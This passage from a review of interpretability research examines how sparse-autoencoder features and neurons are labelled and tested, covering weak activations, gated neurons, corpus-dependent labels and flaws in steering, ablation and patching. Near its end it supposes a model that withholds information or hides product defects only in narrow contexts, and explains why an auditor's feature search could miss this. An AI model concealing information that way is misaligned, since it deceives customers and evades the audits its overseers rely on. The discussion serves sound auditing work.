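Their SAE may also produce some real noise by design, because it always keeps exactly eight features active per token. If five are enough to represent a token well, the other three will still be active, and their activations may mean very little.

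Some researchers discard weak activations before interpreting features. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025), for instance, interprets only text that activates a feature above a threshold of 15. A higher threshold leaves fewer features, but they are easier to interpret. The right threshold also depends on the SAE. The paper suggests that a crosscoder, which combines activations from several layers, may need a lower one, so comparing it with another SAE at the same threshold may be unfair.

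*Scaling Monosemanticity* found that labels fit weak activations poorly, but the labels may be at fault. *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) therefore uses a test that needs no labels. A judge sees five excerpts of 32 tokens, four that activate the feature at about the same strength and one that does not activate it at all, and has to pick the odd one out. If the judge succeeds more often than the 20 per cent expected from guessing, the four excerpts have something recognisable in common, whether or not anybody can put it into words.

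The researchers did the task themselves for 105 features of a small language model, SmolLM2 135M, and were right 64 per cent of the time overall and 78 per cent of the time for the strongest tenth of activations. They also had Llama 3.1 70B judge 1,800 features. Accuracy fell as activation weakened, but stayed well above chance even in the weakest tenth. For the features that were easiest to interpret overall, accuracy was above 75 per cent in every tenth.

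This is strong evidence against treating all weak activations as noise, but weaker evidence about how specific their meaning is. The odd one out activates some other feature, so it will often be about an unrelated subject, and a vague resemblance among the other four excerpts may be enough to identify it. Those four also have their active tokens marked, while the odd one out has random tokens marked. If a feature tends to fire on verbs, a marked comma could reveal the odd one out.

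In another version, all five excerpts activate the feature, but one comes from a different band of activation strength. If strength made no difference to meaning, Llama could only guess, and would pick the right excerpt 20 per cent of the time. It found a weak excerpt among four of the strongest 51 per cent of the time, but a strong excerpt among four weak ones only about 13 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing.

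That lopsided result helps decide between the explanations. If weak activations usually had a clear second meaning, as with neuron 136, a strong excerpt would stand out among weak ones like a snowmobile among dogs. Llama instead tended to pick one of the weak excerpts, as we would expect if most of them were loose versions of the feature's main theme and a few were unrelated to it, because an unrelated excerpt looks odder than a clear example of the theme. Paulo and Belrose conclude more cautiously that most features cannot be simple on-off detectors of a single concept. The figures are averages over 3,700 features, so some features may still have a separate meaning at low strength.

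In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) recorded individual numbers in the internal state of Llama 3.2 3B while it read news articles in four categories. They call these numbers neurons, although they are entries in the list that a whole layer outputs. For each category, a neuron's activations formed a bell curve, and in the neurons most relevant to the task the four curves had different centres.

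Neuron 1525 was associated mainly with science and technology. Articles purely about technology, such as reports on new chips, fell in the middle of that category's activation range. Articles that mixed technology with business were near the top, and some that touched on sport or world affairs were near the bottom. A labeller who read only the top of the range would describe the mix of technology and business and miss the articles purely about technology.

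Haider and colleagues tested this by making the model forget one category. They set the chosen neurons to zero, either always or only when a neuron's activation was within 2.5 standard deviations of its average for that category. Both methods reduced accuracy on the target category by about 93 points. Accuracy on the other categories fell by 66 points when the neurons were always set to zero and by 48 points when they were set to zero only within that range.

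The bands contain information, but they overlap a lot. A range of 2.5 standard deviations either side of the average includes almost 99 per cent of a category's activations. It also includes 93 per cent of the activations of another category with the same spread and an average one standard deviation away. Any range would produce part of the improvement, because switching a neuron off some of the time disturbs the model less than switching it off all the time.

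### Neurons with more than one "strongest"

Both sides of this dispute assume that a component's activations can be put in order from weak to strong. In many current language models, including the Llama and OLMo families, that doesn't work for neurons. These models use gated neurons, which take two readings of the model's internal state x and multiply them. In the most common design, SwiGLU, the activation is

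a = Swish(g) · h, where g = w_gate · x and h = w_in · x

The two w's are lists of learned weights, and Swish(g) = g / (1 + e^(−g)). The neuron then adds a times an output direction, w_out, to the internal state. For large positive g, Swish(g) is nearly g. For negative g it is slightly negative, never below about −0.28. Since g and h can each be positive or negative, there are four combinations:

| g | h | Activation |
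|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.64 |
| 2 | −1.5 | −2.64 |
| −1 | 5 | −1.34 |
| −1 | −5 | 1.34 |

An activation is positive when g and h are both positive or both negative, and these two cases may correspond to completely different text. When g is negative, the activation tends to be small however large h is, so a ranking by size will mostly contain cases where g is positive.

Whether an activation is the neuron's highest or lowest is a matter of convention, because reversing the signs of both w_in and w_out turns the highest activation into the lowest without changing the neuron's contribution to the model. This is not true of older ReLU neurons, which replace negative totals with zero, or of SAE features.

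Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, present a tool that shows the strongest examples separately for each of the four combinations. Their main example is a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B, whose output direction corresponds to the word "again". They ran the model on about 20 million tokens. The results for this neuron were:

| Signs of g and h | Most extreme activation | What the strongest examples have in common |
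|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 3.48 | No obvious pattern |
| g positive, h negative | −5.12 | The next word is usually an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "instead" |
| g negative, h positive | (not among the extremes) | No obvious pattern |
| Both negative | 1.58 | "Again" is a likely next word, as after "once" |

The neuron's behaviour is easiest to understand in the last row, which covers 17 per cent of cases and has no activation above 1.58. A labeller who took the highest activations would see only examples from the first row. The next word is "often" in one and "body" in another, so the labeller would probably conclude that the neuron had no meaning. Sampling evenly from all positive activations would help less than expected, because it would mix examples from the first and last rows.

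But Gerstner and Schütze found the pattern by separating the combinations and then looking at the strongest examples within one of them. They describe only this neuron in detail, so it is unclear how often a neuron's combinations differ this much.

### Testing a new component

The strongest examples are a reasonable basis for naming most SAE features, and the weaker ones show how far to broaden the name. The strongest examples are less reliable for labelling ordinary neurons, because a neuron's weaker activations are more likely to have an unrelated meaning and account for much of its effect. Some components have values that vary around an average on every token, so neither end of their range is naturally the weak one. Gated neurons' activations need to be separated by sign before they are ranked by strength.

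These are only tendencies, and it is better to test a component directly than to rely on how rarely it fires. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) compared how often units were silent with how well people could interpret them and found only a weak, statistically insignificant relationship.

A reasonable test would combine Paulo and Belrose's two tasks with an ablation of each band. The odd-one-out task shows whether the weak excerpts have anything in common. Hiding a strong excerpt among weak ones shows whether they have a theme of their own. Removing only the weak activations, and replacing them with the average if the component is rarely silent, shows whether they matter to the output. The results would point to different labels:

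| What the weak activations have in common | Effect of removing them | Suitable label |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing recognisable | Small | The one from the strongest examples |
| A looser version of the strong theme | Any | A broader version of that label |
| A theme of their own | Any | A separate label for each band |
| Nothing recognisable | Large | The one from the strongest examples, marked as incomplete |

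In the last case, a description of the effect might help if the effect is consistent enough to describe. The odd-one-out task should also include near misses, so that a vague resemblance is not enough to pass.

With 50 questions per band, a judge would need 16 right answers to show that it was not guessing, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Testing ten bands would take 500 questions per component, and even if every band were pure noise, there would be about a 27 per cent chance that at least one passed. Asking that many questions about each of millions of features would be too much work, but an auditor could do it for the few dozen that a search had found.

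## Does a label hold on inputs it was not drawn from?

A labeller who samples a component's activations at every strength still sees only those that one body of text produced. The strongest examples are only the strongest in that corpus. On very different text, the component may respond in a way that the labeller would not expect from the examples.

### One neuron, three meanings

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found that a neuron's strongest activations can suggest different labels on different datasets. They studied neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, a language model. In 164,246 questions from Quora, the neuron responded most strongly to questions about the meaning of songs, such as "Angel" by Eric Clapton. In 58,645 passages from Wikipedia, its strongest examples were sentences that began with a date and described an event. In 198,085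 sentences from online novels, they were descriptions of characters taking things out of coats, pockets and briefcases.

A researcher who saw only the Quora questions would have labelled the neuron "questions about what a song means", and testing that label on more Quora questions would probably have supported it.

To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues added a fourth corpus, a random sample of 203,736 Wikipedia sentences. BERT's last layer outputs 768 numbers at a special marker that opens each sentence, and researchers often use these numbers as a summary of the sentence. The paper calls each of the 768 positions a neuron. The team also made random directions, each a randomly weighted sum of the 768 numbers, and ranked the sentences by that sum.

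Annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. They knew which corpus a set came from but not how the researchers had chosen the sentences. Two people judged each set:

| How the researchers chose the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators saw a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Strongest for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
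| At random | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% |

Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora, whereas a neuron with one consistent meaning would have one. This average comes from a small sample. The paper describes 25 neurons, but its counts for the separate corpora add up to 25, which suggests that these are 25 sets of sentences from fewer neurons.

### Why the strongest examples resemble each other

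One of the three causes the researchers give is that each corpus covers only a narrow range of English. A simple classifier could usually identify a sentence's corpus from its 768 activation values, so the corpora occupy different regions of BERT's activation space. The direction that picks out song titles among Quora questions picks out something else among sentences from novels.

Merging the corpora would not solve this. The researchers compared the corpora in pairs for every neuron, and in 62 per cent of comparisons the ranges of the ten highest activations did not overlap. In those cases, the ten strongest sentences from the merged pair would all come from one corpus, so the labeller would never see the pattern in the other.

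Another cause is that BERT gives similar numbers to similar sentences. The sentences at the far end of a direction are often close neighbours, so they resemble each other whether or not the direction represents anything. To test this, the researchers compared the similarities among a direction's top ten sentences with the similarities between each of these sentences and its nearest neighbours. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between the two sets averaged 0.026 where annotators had seen a pattern and 0.010 where they had not. The difference is statistically significant, but both numbers are so small that the closeness of neighbouring sentences may explain only part of the effect.

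The last cause is the annotators. One found 0.56 patterns per set and another found 1.6, so some patterns were probably imagined.

A few odd sentences don't seem to fully explain the illusion, because the patterns still changed between corpora after the researchers removed the most unusual 10 per cent of Quora questions. Before that, the 1 per cent of questions least like the rest took up 48 per cent of the top-ten places on Quora, and a question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons.

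Some meanings held across all four corpora, but the researchers found them by counting words, not by reading the strongest examples. They sorted sentences into five bands by activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent from band to band. Within a single corpus, 23 to 30 per cent of the pairs of neurons and words showed such a trend, compared with 1.7 per cent expected by chance. In all four corpora, 1.9 per cent of pairs showed one, far more than would do so in all four by chance. But the words that did this most often were ones like "can", "is" and "that", which a reader would be unlikely to pick out from ten sentences about songs.

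### What the random directions show

The random directions are a more serious problem for labelling by top examples than the change in patterns between corpora, which a defender of the method could handle by calling the neurons polysemantic and writing longer labels. A labeller who sees a theme in a component's strongest examples infers that the component represents that theme. But annotators saw themes just as often for random directions, which training had not singled out to represent anything. Those themes covered an average of 6.9 of the ten sentences, compared with 6.8 for neurons. A shared theme is therefore weak evidence that a component is a meaningful unit of the model, even if the label fits all ten examples.

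The 768 entries in a BERT layer's output may be an unusually bad case, because little in the network's design distinguishes a single entry from a mixture of several. When neurons replace negative totals with zero, the operation applies to each neuron separately, so training is more likely to give a single neuron its own meaning.

SAE features should do better still, because training selects directions that are rarely active and useful for reconstructing the model's state. Paulo and colleagues used an SAE with random weights as a control. On tests covering the full range of activations, labels for its features had median scores of 0.55 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection, barely above the 0.51 for random labels. Labels for trained features scored about 0.75 on both tests. These scores don't show whether a person who saw only the ten strongest examples could tell a random feature from a trained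 one.

Trained features also outperformed random vectors in a test on the vision model DINOv2. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) measured how well features capture broad categories that include many narrower ones. Of 491,520 SAE features, only 479 (0.1 per cent) scored above 0.99, compared with 6 of the same number of random vectors.

These controls make it unlikely that most feature labels are illusions like those found in BERT. But a feature can represent something real and still get a label that holds in only one corpus.

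### The same features on four corpora

van der Ben and colleagues labelled the same SAE features separately on four corpora. The Pile is a mixed collection that had also served to train the SAEs, C4 is general web text, and the other two were Wikipedia and computer code from GitHub. For each feature, a language model read up to ten of the strongest excerpts from one corpus and wrote a label, which the researchers then scored on that corpus. The table gives shortened versions of the labels for four features, with their simulation scores. The first two features come from Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model, and the others from Pythia-160M.

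| Feature | The Pile | C4 | Wikipedia | GitHub code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4081 | Titles, headings and opening sentences (0.68) | The end of a phrase (0.81) | Passive constructions with "by" (0.64) | Assembly-language code, especially comments (0.48) |
| 63699 | Headings, titles and introductions (0.68) | Physical properties of objects (0.77) | Attribution of statements and beliefs (0.82) | Assembly-language code (0.82) |
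| 3070 | Products, services and technical processes (0.81) | Promotional text about businesses (0.74) | Disclosures and directives (0.44) | Assembly-language comments (0.74) |
| 7223 | Bacteria and infection (0.87) | Diseases, viruses and bacteria (0.88) | Diseases and medical conditions (0.69) | Computer viruses (0.79) |

Feature 7223 seems to have a single meaning, since "viruses and infections, in bodies or computers" would fit all four corpora. Feature 4081 looks much more like neuron 221. Three of the four features, from two different models, got a label about assembly language, a low-level programming language. This is suspicious, because those labels may describe the GitHub sample more than the features. The researchers picked these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how common the problem is.

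Feature 63699 has four unrelated labels, and each scores between 0.68 and 0.82 on its own corpus. These scores don't measure whether a label holds on other corpora. Finding out whether "headings, titles and introductions" holds on code would require testing that label on code.

Comparing the labels automatically would not help much either. Rewordings of the same label averaged about 0.95 on a standard measure of text similarity. The four labels for feature 7223 averaged 0.86, and the four for feature 4081 still averaged 0.81, even though they have no obvious concept in common.

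Across all the features, the researchers measured how consistently the scores distinguished one feature from another when the corpus changed. A value of 1 means perfect consistency, and a value near 0 means almost none. For simulation scores, the value was 0.03 on Pythia-160M and 0.16 on Apertus-8B. For detection scores, it was 0.15 and 0.41. This inconsistency was not visible in the averages. On Pythia-160M, the mean detection score was between 0.66 and 0.69 on every corpus.

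Some of the inconsistency is legitimate, because a feature for encyclopaedic prose ought to behave differently on code. But the researchers report poor consistency even between the Pile and C4, which are both general text. They attribute this to noise in which excerpts were sampled, so a drop in score on a new corpus does not by itself show that a label has failed there.

*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) measures the noise by drawing many random samples from one dataset, allowing repeats, and running the labelling method on each. The share of runs that produce a given label indicates how stable the label is. This would expose a label that depends on a few examples that happened to be sampled. It would not have exposed the mistake about neuron 221, because all the samples would have come from the same dataset of Quora questions.

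### Features that a corpus never activates

The choice of corpus also determines which features get a label. Van der Ben and colleagues found 258 Pythia-160M features that were active on at least one corpus, but only 190 were active on all four. For Apertus-8B the numbers were 264 and 189. Each corpus had only 320,000 tokens, so some features may be missing from a corpus simply because they are rarely active.

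Rarity explains less of the gap that Paulo and colleagues found with ten million tokens. In their test, 15 per cent of features never activated on RedPajama, a collection of web text, compared with only 1 per cent on the Pile. Their SAE for Gemma 2 9B has 131,000 features per layer, so about 18,000 features in an average layer activated on the Pile but not on RedPajama. An auditor who used only RedPajama would have no activating examples, strong or weak, for any of them.

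Passage length also affected the share of silent features, which fell from 15 to 5 per cent when the researchers lengthened the passages from 256 tokens to 1,024, the length used in training the SAE. Some features apparently need a long stretch of text before they fire.

Among features that fired, the choice of corpus made little difference to the scores. The median detection score was 0.74 on RedPajama and 0.76 on the Pile, and the researchers conclude that active features are about equally interpretable on both. This helps anyone comparing SAEs, but feature 63699 shows that scores can be similar even when the labels differ.

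### New text that resembles the old

A label should at least hold on new text of the same kind as the examples behind it. Tian and colleagues devised a sensitivity test that checks whether the feature itself activates on such text. For each feature, GPT-4.1 mini read 15 short excerpts and wrote ten new texts like them. Ten of the excerpts were those with the strongest activations, and the other five were chosen with a preference for strong activations. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it.

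In early trials, the new texts were less likely to activate the feature when GPT-4.1 mini was also given a label, apparently because the labels were sometimes too general.

Most features did well, with an average sensitivity between 0.85 and 0.87 in SAEs with a million features trained on Gemma 2 2B. But of 1,347 features whose labels had scored at least 0.9, 82 fired on no more than half of the new texts, including 23 that fired on no more than two of the ten and 8 that never fired. For three of those eight, the new texts began with the words that should have activated the feature, so the features may not have fired because those words had no context before them.

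A feature that fires on 80 per cent of similar texts overall would fire on five or fewer out of ten about 3 per cent of the time, so some of the 82 may have scored that low by chance. Chance is very unlikely to explain the 23.

The new texts might also have failed to activate a feature because they were poor imitations, so people judged 62 of the failed texts, mixed with real examples and unrelated texts. They rated 79 per cent of the failed texts as indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, compared with 83 per cent for other real examples. Even a careful reader of these features' examples would wrongly expect such texts to activate them.

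One known cause is feature absorption. Suppose an SAE has a feature for mathematics and another for algebra. Training penalises activity, so the SAE can reduce the penalty by leaving the mathematics feature off whenever the algebra feature is on. The label "mathematics" would then fit every activating example, but the feature would not activate on algebra. This may be one reason larger SAEs do worse. SAEs with 65,000 features had an average sensitivity of 0.92 to 0.94.

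If a feature labelled "harmful requests" does not activate, an auditor therefore has only weak evidence that the request is harmless. The study's results may even be too optimistic, because it left out features with fewer than 15 activating examples in two million tokens and features that often stopped activating when the researchers shortened the examples. Together these filters removed 79 per cent of the features in the largest SAEs.

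Labels deserve less confidence on text unlike anything in the SAE's training data. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) points out that training an SAE to reconstruct activations does not guarantee how its features will behave on unfamiliar inputs. A feature may detect a new concept accurately but cover only part of it. Features can also miss information on familiar inputs. On Imagenette, a small image dataset, a simple classifier trained on the model's original activations scored 0.998 on a measure combining precision and recall, while the best combinations of features from two types of SAE scored 0.897 and 0.752. The comparison is uneven because the classifier had more help from labelled images, but it suggests that a model can hold information that a search through its SAE features would miss.

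### Uses too rare to sample

Even if the right context is in the corpus and the feature fires on it, the labeller may never see an example. Suppose that 1 per cent of a feature's activations come from the context an auditor cares about, such as customers asking about a product's defects, and that none of these are among the strongest. A labeller who reads only the strongest examples will never see the context. With n randomly chosen examples, the chance of seeing it at least once is

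1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the share of activations that come from that context. This gives:

| Share of activations from the context | Chance of seeing it in 40 examples | Examples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 33% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | 4% | about 3,000 |

Stratified sampling makes almost no difference. If all the relevant activations fell in the same tenth of the range, they would make up 10 per cent of that tenth, and four draws from it would include at least one of them 34 per cent of the time.

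A labeller also needs to see more than one example of a pattern. One who reads 39 excerpts about merger memos and one about a faulty kettle will sensibly ignore the kettle. In the BERT study, a pattern counted only if at least three of the ten sentences fitted it. If 1 per cent of excerpts fit a pattern, the chance of getting at least three of them in a sample of 40 is less than 1 per cent.

Reading 3,000 examples per feature might be affordable. If the cost rose in proportion to the number of examples, Paulo and colleagues' $200 for a million labels would become $15,000. But a language model asked for a short description of 3,000 excerpts would probably leave out the three from the relevant context. Many features also have fewer than 3,000 activations to sample. In the 131,000-feature SAE, about 30 per cent of features fired no more than 200 times on ten million tokens of RedPajama. If 0.1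 per cent of such a feature's activations come from the relevant context, even a sample of all 200 would probably include none of them.

### Sampling from suspect contexts

Changing the corpus is more efficient. If a context provides 1 per cent of a feature's activations, including 100 times as much of that context raises its share to about half, so a sample of 40 will contain about 20 relevant examples. Some audits have used only generic prompts and so did not get this benefit.

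The auditor should label the feature separately on the suspect text and on ordinary text, because a single label for both could easily be vague. In the invented example from the start, the label from ordinary text might be "confidential business documents" and the label from suspect text might be "questions the company would rather not answer". The second label would give the auditor a reason to test whether the feature makes the model withhold anything, though neither label would prove that it does.

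Suspect text also makes an illusion like BERT's more likely. If every document in a corpus is about concealment, the strongest examples for a feature that responds to commas will be about concealment too. To check that the feature is more active when concealment is present, the auditor needs text with the same subjects and format but nothing to conceal. Labelling random directions on the same corpus would also help. If they get labels about concealment as often as features do, the feature's label is little evidence that it responds to concealment.

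All of this requires the auditor to have a fairly specific suspicion. An auditor who suspects that a model hides product defects can write a thousand conversations about defects. But if the model hides them only when the customer mentions a particular regulator, and no customer in those conversations does, the sample will contain no examples of the behaviour. Even if the auditor guesses the right context, the SAE may have no feature that fires reliably there, so finding nothing would not show that the model doesn't hide defects.

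## Does intervening on a component show what it normally does?

Intervening lets a researcher test a component without first finding suitable text in a corpus. For example, a researcher who suspects that a feature makes a model withhold information can raise the feature's activation and see what happens. But the altered model differs slightly from the one people use, and its behaviour supports a label only if the component has the same effect without the intervention.

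### Steering into unfamiliar states

Some experiments multiply a feature's activation by as much as 15. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) ask whether the results still show how the model normally works. In their example, a small network answers "A" if the total activation of three hidden units is above zero, and "B" otherwise. To steer it towards A, they subtract its average internal state on B inputs from its average on A inputs, and add the result to its state on each B input.

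| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A input | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Second A input | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Either B input | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B input, steered | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B input, steered | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Steering works on both B inputs, but on the first it works through unit 3, which no unsteered input activates. A researcher who looked only at the answers would miss this. In a larger version of the network, the same steered state produces A in some contexts and an unrelated third answer in others.

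Strong steering also makes any effect easy to describe. Paulo and colleagues found that labels for trained features scored higher when they steered more strongly, so comparing two features steered at different strengths would partly measure the difference in strength. Fixing the KL divergence is meant to prevent this.

However, a fixed divergence equalises only the effect on the output. One feature might reach a divergence of 0.25 at an activation of 8, well within its usual range, while another that normally has almost no effect might need an activation of 200. The method therefore makes the largest changes to the features that normally matter least. Reporting the activation alongside the divergence would at least show how large each change was.

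Keeping each activation within its usual range helps, but an intervention can still combine activations in a way that no input does. Suppose two numbers describe a model's state, and natural states fill a circle of radius 10 around the origin. The states (10, 0) and (0, 10) are both natural. Replacing the second number of (10, 0) with the second number of (0, 10) gives (10, 10), which is outside the circle, about 14 units from the origin. Both numbers are in their usual range, but no input produces them together. Grant and colleagues prove that such combinations exist for any shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the axes. Ablation can cause the same problem, because zero may be a normal value for a feature but not alongside the current values of the other features.

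Defenders of intervention can reply that an unfamiliar state isn't necessarily misleading. If later layers respond only to whether a number is positive or negative, making a positive number larger doesn't affect them. Grant and colleagues agree that such changes are harmless to many claims about a model's behaviour. They also trained interventions to stay closer to natural states. In an artificial task, this reduced the distance between natural and altered states from 0.032 to 0.007 while accuracy stayed above 99 per cent, and the interventions transferred better to unfamiliar classes. But they have no general method for telling harmful changes from harmless ones, and staying closer to natural states makes hidden pathways less likely without ruling them out.

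### Ablations that seem to do nothing

An ablation can also understate what a component does, because the rest of the model may make up for the loss. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed single attention layers, which move information between tokens, and found that another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training so that the network learns to manage without them.

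Suppose one layer adds 4 to the model's score for "Paris" and a later layer adds 1. If the later layer adds 4 when the first is removed, the total falls by only 1, so the first layer appears to contribute only a quarter of what it normally does. McGrath and colleagues also found that late MLP layers normally lower the score of the most likely token. If an ablation makes that token less likely, these layers may lower its score by less, which would further reduce the measured effect of the ablation.

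Compensation weakens negative results much more than positive ones. If removing a feature stops the model from outputting "Paris" despite any compensation, the feature probably matters. Researchers can remove several components together, but they need to know which ones act as backups. McGrath and colleagues found that removing a layer affects only a few later layers, which should narrow the search. Researchers can also hold the later layers at their original values so that they can't compensate, but this creates another combination of values that the model would never produce by itself.

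### Patching through a dormant pathway

Patching means copying a component's activation from another run of the model, as Huang and colleagues did. Researchers can also copy only the part of the activation that lies along one direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that this can change a model's behaviour through a pathway that is normally dormant.

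Suppose a component outputs two numbers. The first is 1 for sentences about Paris and −1 for sentences about Rome, but no later layer uses it. Raising the second would make the model say "Paris", but it is normally always 0. The component's two natural states are (1, 0) and (−1, 0).

Copying the first number from a Paris sentence into a Rome sentence has no effect, because nothing uses it. Copying the second has no effect either, because it replaces 0 with 0. But suppose the researcher patches along the diagonal, (1, 1)/√2. The Paris state's position along this direction is 1/√2 and the Rome state's is −1/√2, so the patch adds √2 times the direction to the Rome state:

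(−1, 0) + √2·(1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)

The second number is now 1, which never happens naturally, and the model outputs "Paris". The diagonal differs between the two sentences entirely because of the first number and changes the answer entirely because of the second, so it only seems to be where the model stores the city.

Makelov and colleagues found a case like this in GPT-2 small. The model has to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" with the name that appears only once. To do so, it uses information about whether the repeated name came first or second. They looked for this information with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it has the desired effect. They ran DAS on the neurons of an MLP layer that earlier work had found to contribute little to the task, and on the residual stream just after that layer.

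They measured how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed. A figure above 100 per cent means the patched model preferred the wrong name on average.

| What they patched | Preference removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| All the neurons in the MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| The direction found in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its unused part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
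| The direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its unused part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The "unused part" is the part that has no effect on later layers or, for the residual stream, on the main attention heads that use this information. In the MLP layer, most of the effect depended on that part, as in the Paris example. Patching the whole layer even made the model slightly more confident in the right name. The direction in the residual stream kept nearly all of its effect without its unused part. Makelov and colleagues recommend patching there because nothing computed earlier at that token can bypass it.

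They expect misleading directions to be common in MLP layers. In GPT-2 small, each of these layers turns 3,072 neuron activations into 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the activation dimensions have no effect on later layers. They could still find a misleading direction after replacing the layer's weights with random ones.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed DAS, object to the word "illusion". They argue that finding a direction that changes 4.2 per cent of answers means the search failed, since DAS often finds directions that change many more. The intact model favoured the right name by about 33 to 1, and removing 46.7 per cent of that preference, measured on a logarithmic scale, leaves it at roughly 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues think this reduction is still large for one component,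 because three like it would be enough to change the answer.

Wu and colleagues also argue that testing a direction by removing its unused part can reject a good direction. Their example is a network with three hidden units that copies its input x to its output. The units hold x, 0 and x, and the output is twice the second plus the third, so the third unit carries the signal. They remove the unused part of the third unit's direction and patch along the rest, from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1. They calculate an output of 1.8 instead of 5, which would make the right direction look misleading.

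That result depends on leaving the shortened direction at its reduced length. An ordinary patch requires a direction of length 1, and rescaling the shortened direction to that length gives the full 5. But rescaling the shortened version of a misleading direction in the same network also gives 5, so we can't use this example to tell whether the test works.

The reply also claims that patching between natural runs keeps the model in states that real inputs can produce. The Paris example contradicts this, since no input produces (0, 1). Grant and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote the reply, later found that patches made with a version of DAS moved a language model's states away from their natural distribution.

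Wu and colleagues make a stronger argument when they point out that the dormant pathway is a real property of the network. But a label for what a component normally does is accurate only if the model also uses that pathway on real inputs. SAE features should be less prone to this problem than directions found by DAS, because SAE training does not select features for their effect on the output.

### Large damage from features that cancel out

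Researchers often rank features by how much removing them damages the model, then study the top-ranked ones. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* shows that in several models these features rank highly for a reason other than representing a concept.

Massive activations are huge values in a few entries of a model's internal state, mostly at a few tokens and often regardless of what the text is about. Because of them, a single direction accounted for 70 to 99.9 per cent of the variance in the middle layers of the ten models studied. An SAE has to reconstruct this direction and can do so in many ways.

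Suppose the state is (100, 0). One feature with the direction (1, 0) could reconstruct it. So could two features with the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), each with an activation of 50, because their second numbers cancel. If a researcher removes the second feature, the reconstruction becomes (50, 50). The model then receives a second number of 50 instead of 0, and its predictions may get much worse, whatever text the removed feature responds to.

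The researchers tested this explanation by removing only the part of each top feature that lay outside the dominant direction. In four models, this did 88 to 100 per cent as much damage as removing the whole feature, which is what broken cancellation would produce.

They also trained SAEs repeatedly on the same model from different random starting points. On GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most damaging features had no close match in another run. In the five worst-affected models, the average ranged from 43.5 to 48, compared with 19 to 27 for 50 features chosen at random. These features are poor candidates for a model's most important concepts, although a feature that fails to recur can still mean something.

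The problem does not affect every model or every feature. In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, 87 and 92 per cent of the top 50 recurred, which is reassuring for the studies of causal labels that used those models. Even in the affected models, the problem was mostly confined to the top of the ranking. It was also partly caused by setting features to zero. When the researchers instead replaced each non-zero activation with another non-zero value from the feature's range, 83 per cent of GPT-2's top 50 recurred, though only 27.5 per cent of Pythia-1.4B's did.

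Some features, at most 4 per cent of the total, partly align with the dominant direction. Excluding them from the ranking raised the share of the top 50 that recurred to between 77.5 and 96 per cent in the affected models. On GPT-2, the average damage per top feature fell from 0.097 to 0.013, so most of the apparent importance had come from the excluded features. Another remedy is to remove the dominant direction before training the SAE. In Pythia-1.4B, this raised the average score for the top features' labels from 0.55 to 0.73 with one pair of labelling and scoring models, where guessing would score 0.5. Scores also rose in four of the other affected models, but fell in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B.

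### Deleting class-selective units

Overall damage was also at the centre of an older dispute about vision networks. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether units that respond mainly to one class of image matter more than others. They defined a unit's selectivity as

(a − b) / (a + b)

where a is its average activation on the class that activates it most and b is its average on all the other classes. A unit that averages 3 on dogs and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.5.

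They then deleted units and measured the loss over all classes. In a network trained on handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity had almost no correlation with the damage from deleting it (0.095). In one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, deleting more selective units tended to do less damage (−0.428), mostly because of the early layers. They concluded that studying highly selective units might be misleading. This challenged labelling, because selective units are usually the easiest to label.

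Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, measured how deleting a unit affected accuracy on each class. Deleting a unit that responded to beds reduced a scene classifier's overall accuracy from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. With 365 classes, a fall of 23 points in one class lowers the average by 0.06 points. Deleting more selective units reduced overall accuracy less, as Morcos and colleagues had found, but reduced accuracy on the most affected class more.

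In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) first identified the units whose removal most reduced a network's ability to tell ski resorts from other scenes, then found that the top four detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing these four of the layer's 512 units reduced accuracy on ski resorts from 81.4 to 64.0 per cent, where chance is 50 per cent. Removing the top 20 reduced it to 53.5 per cent, while accuracy over all classes fell only from 53.3 to 52.6 per cent.

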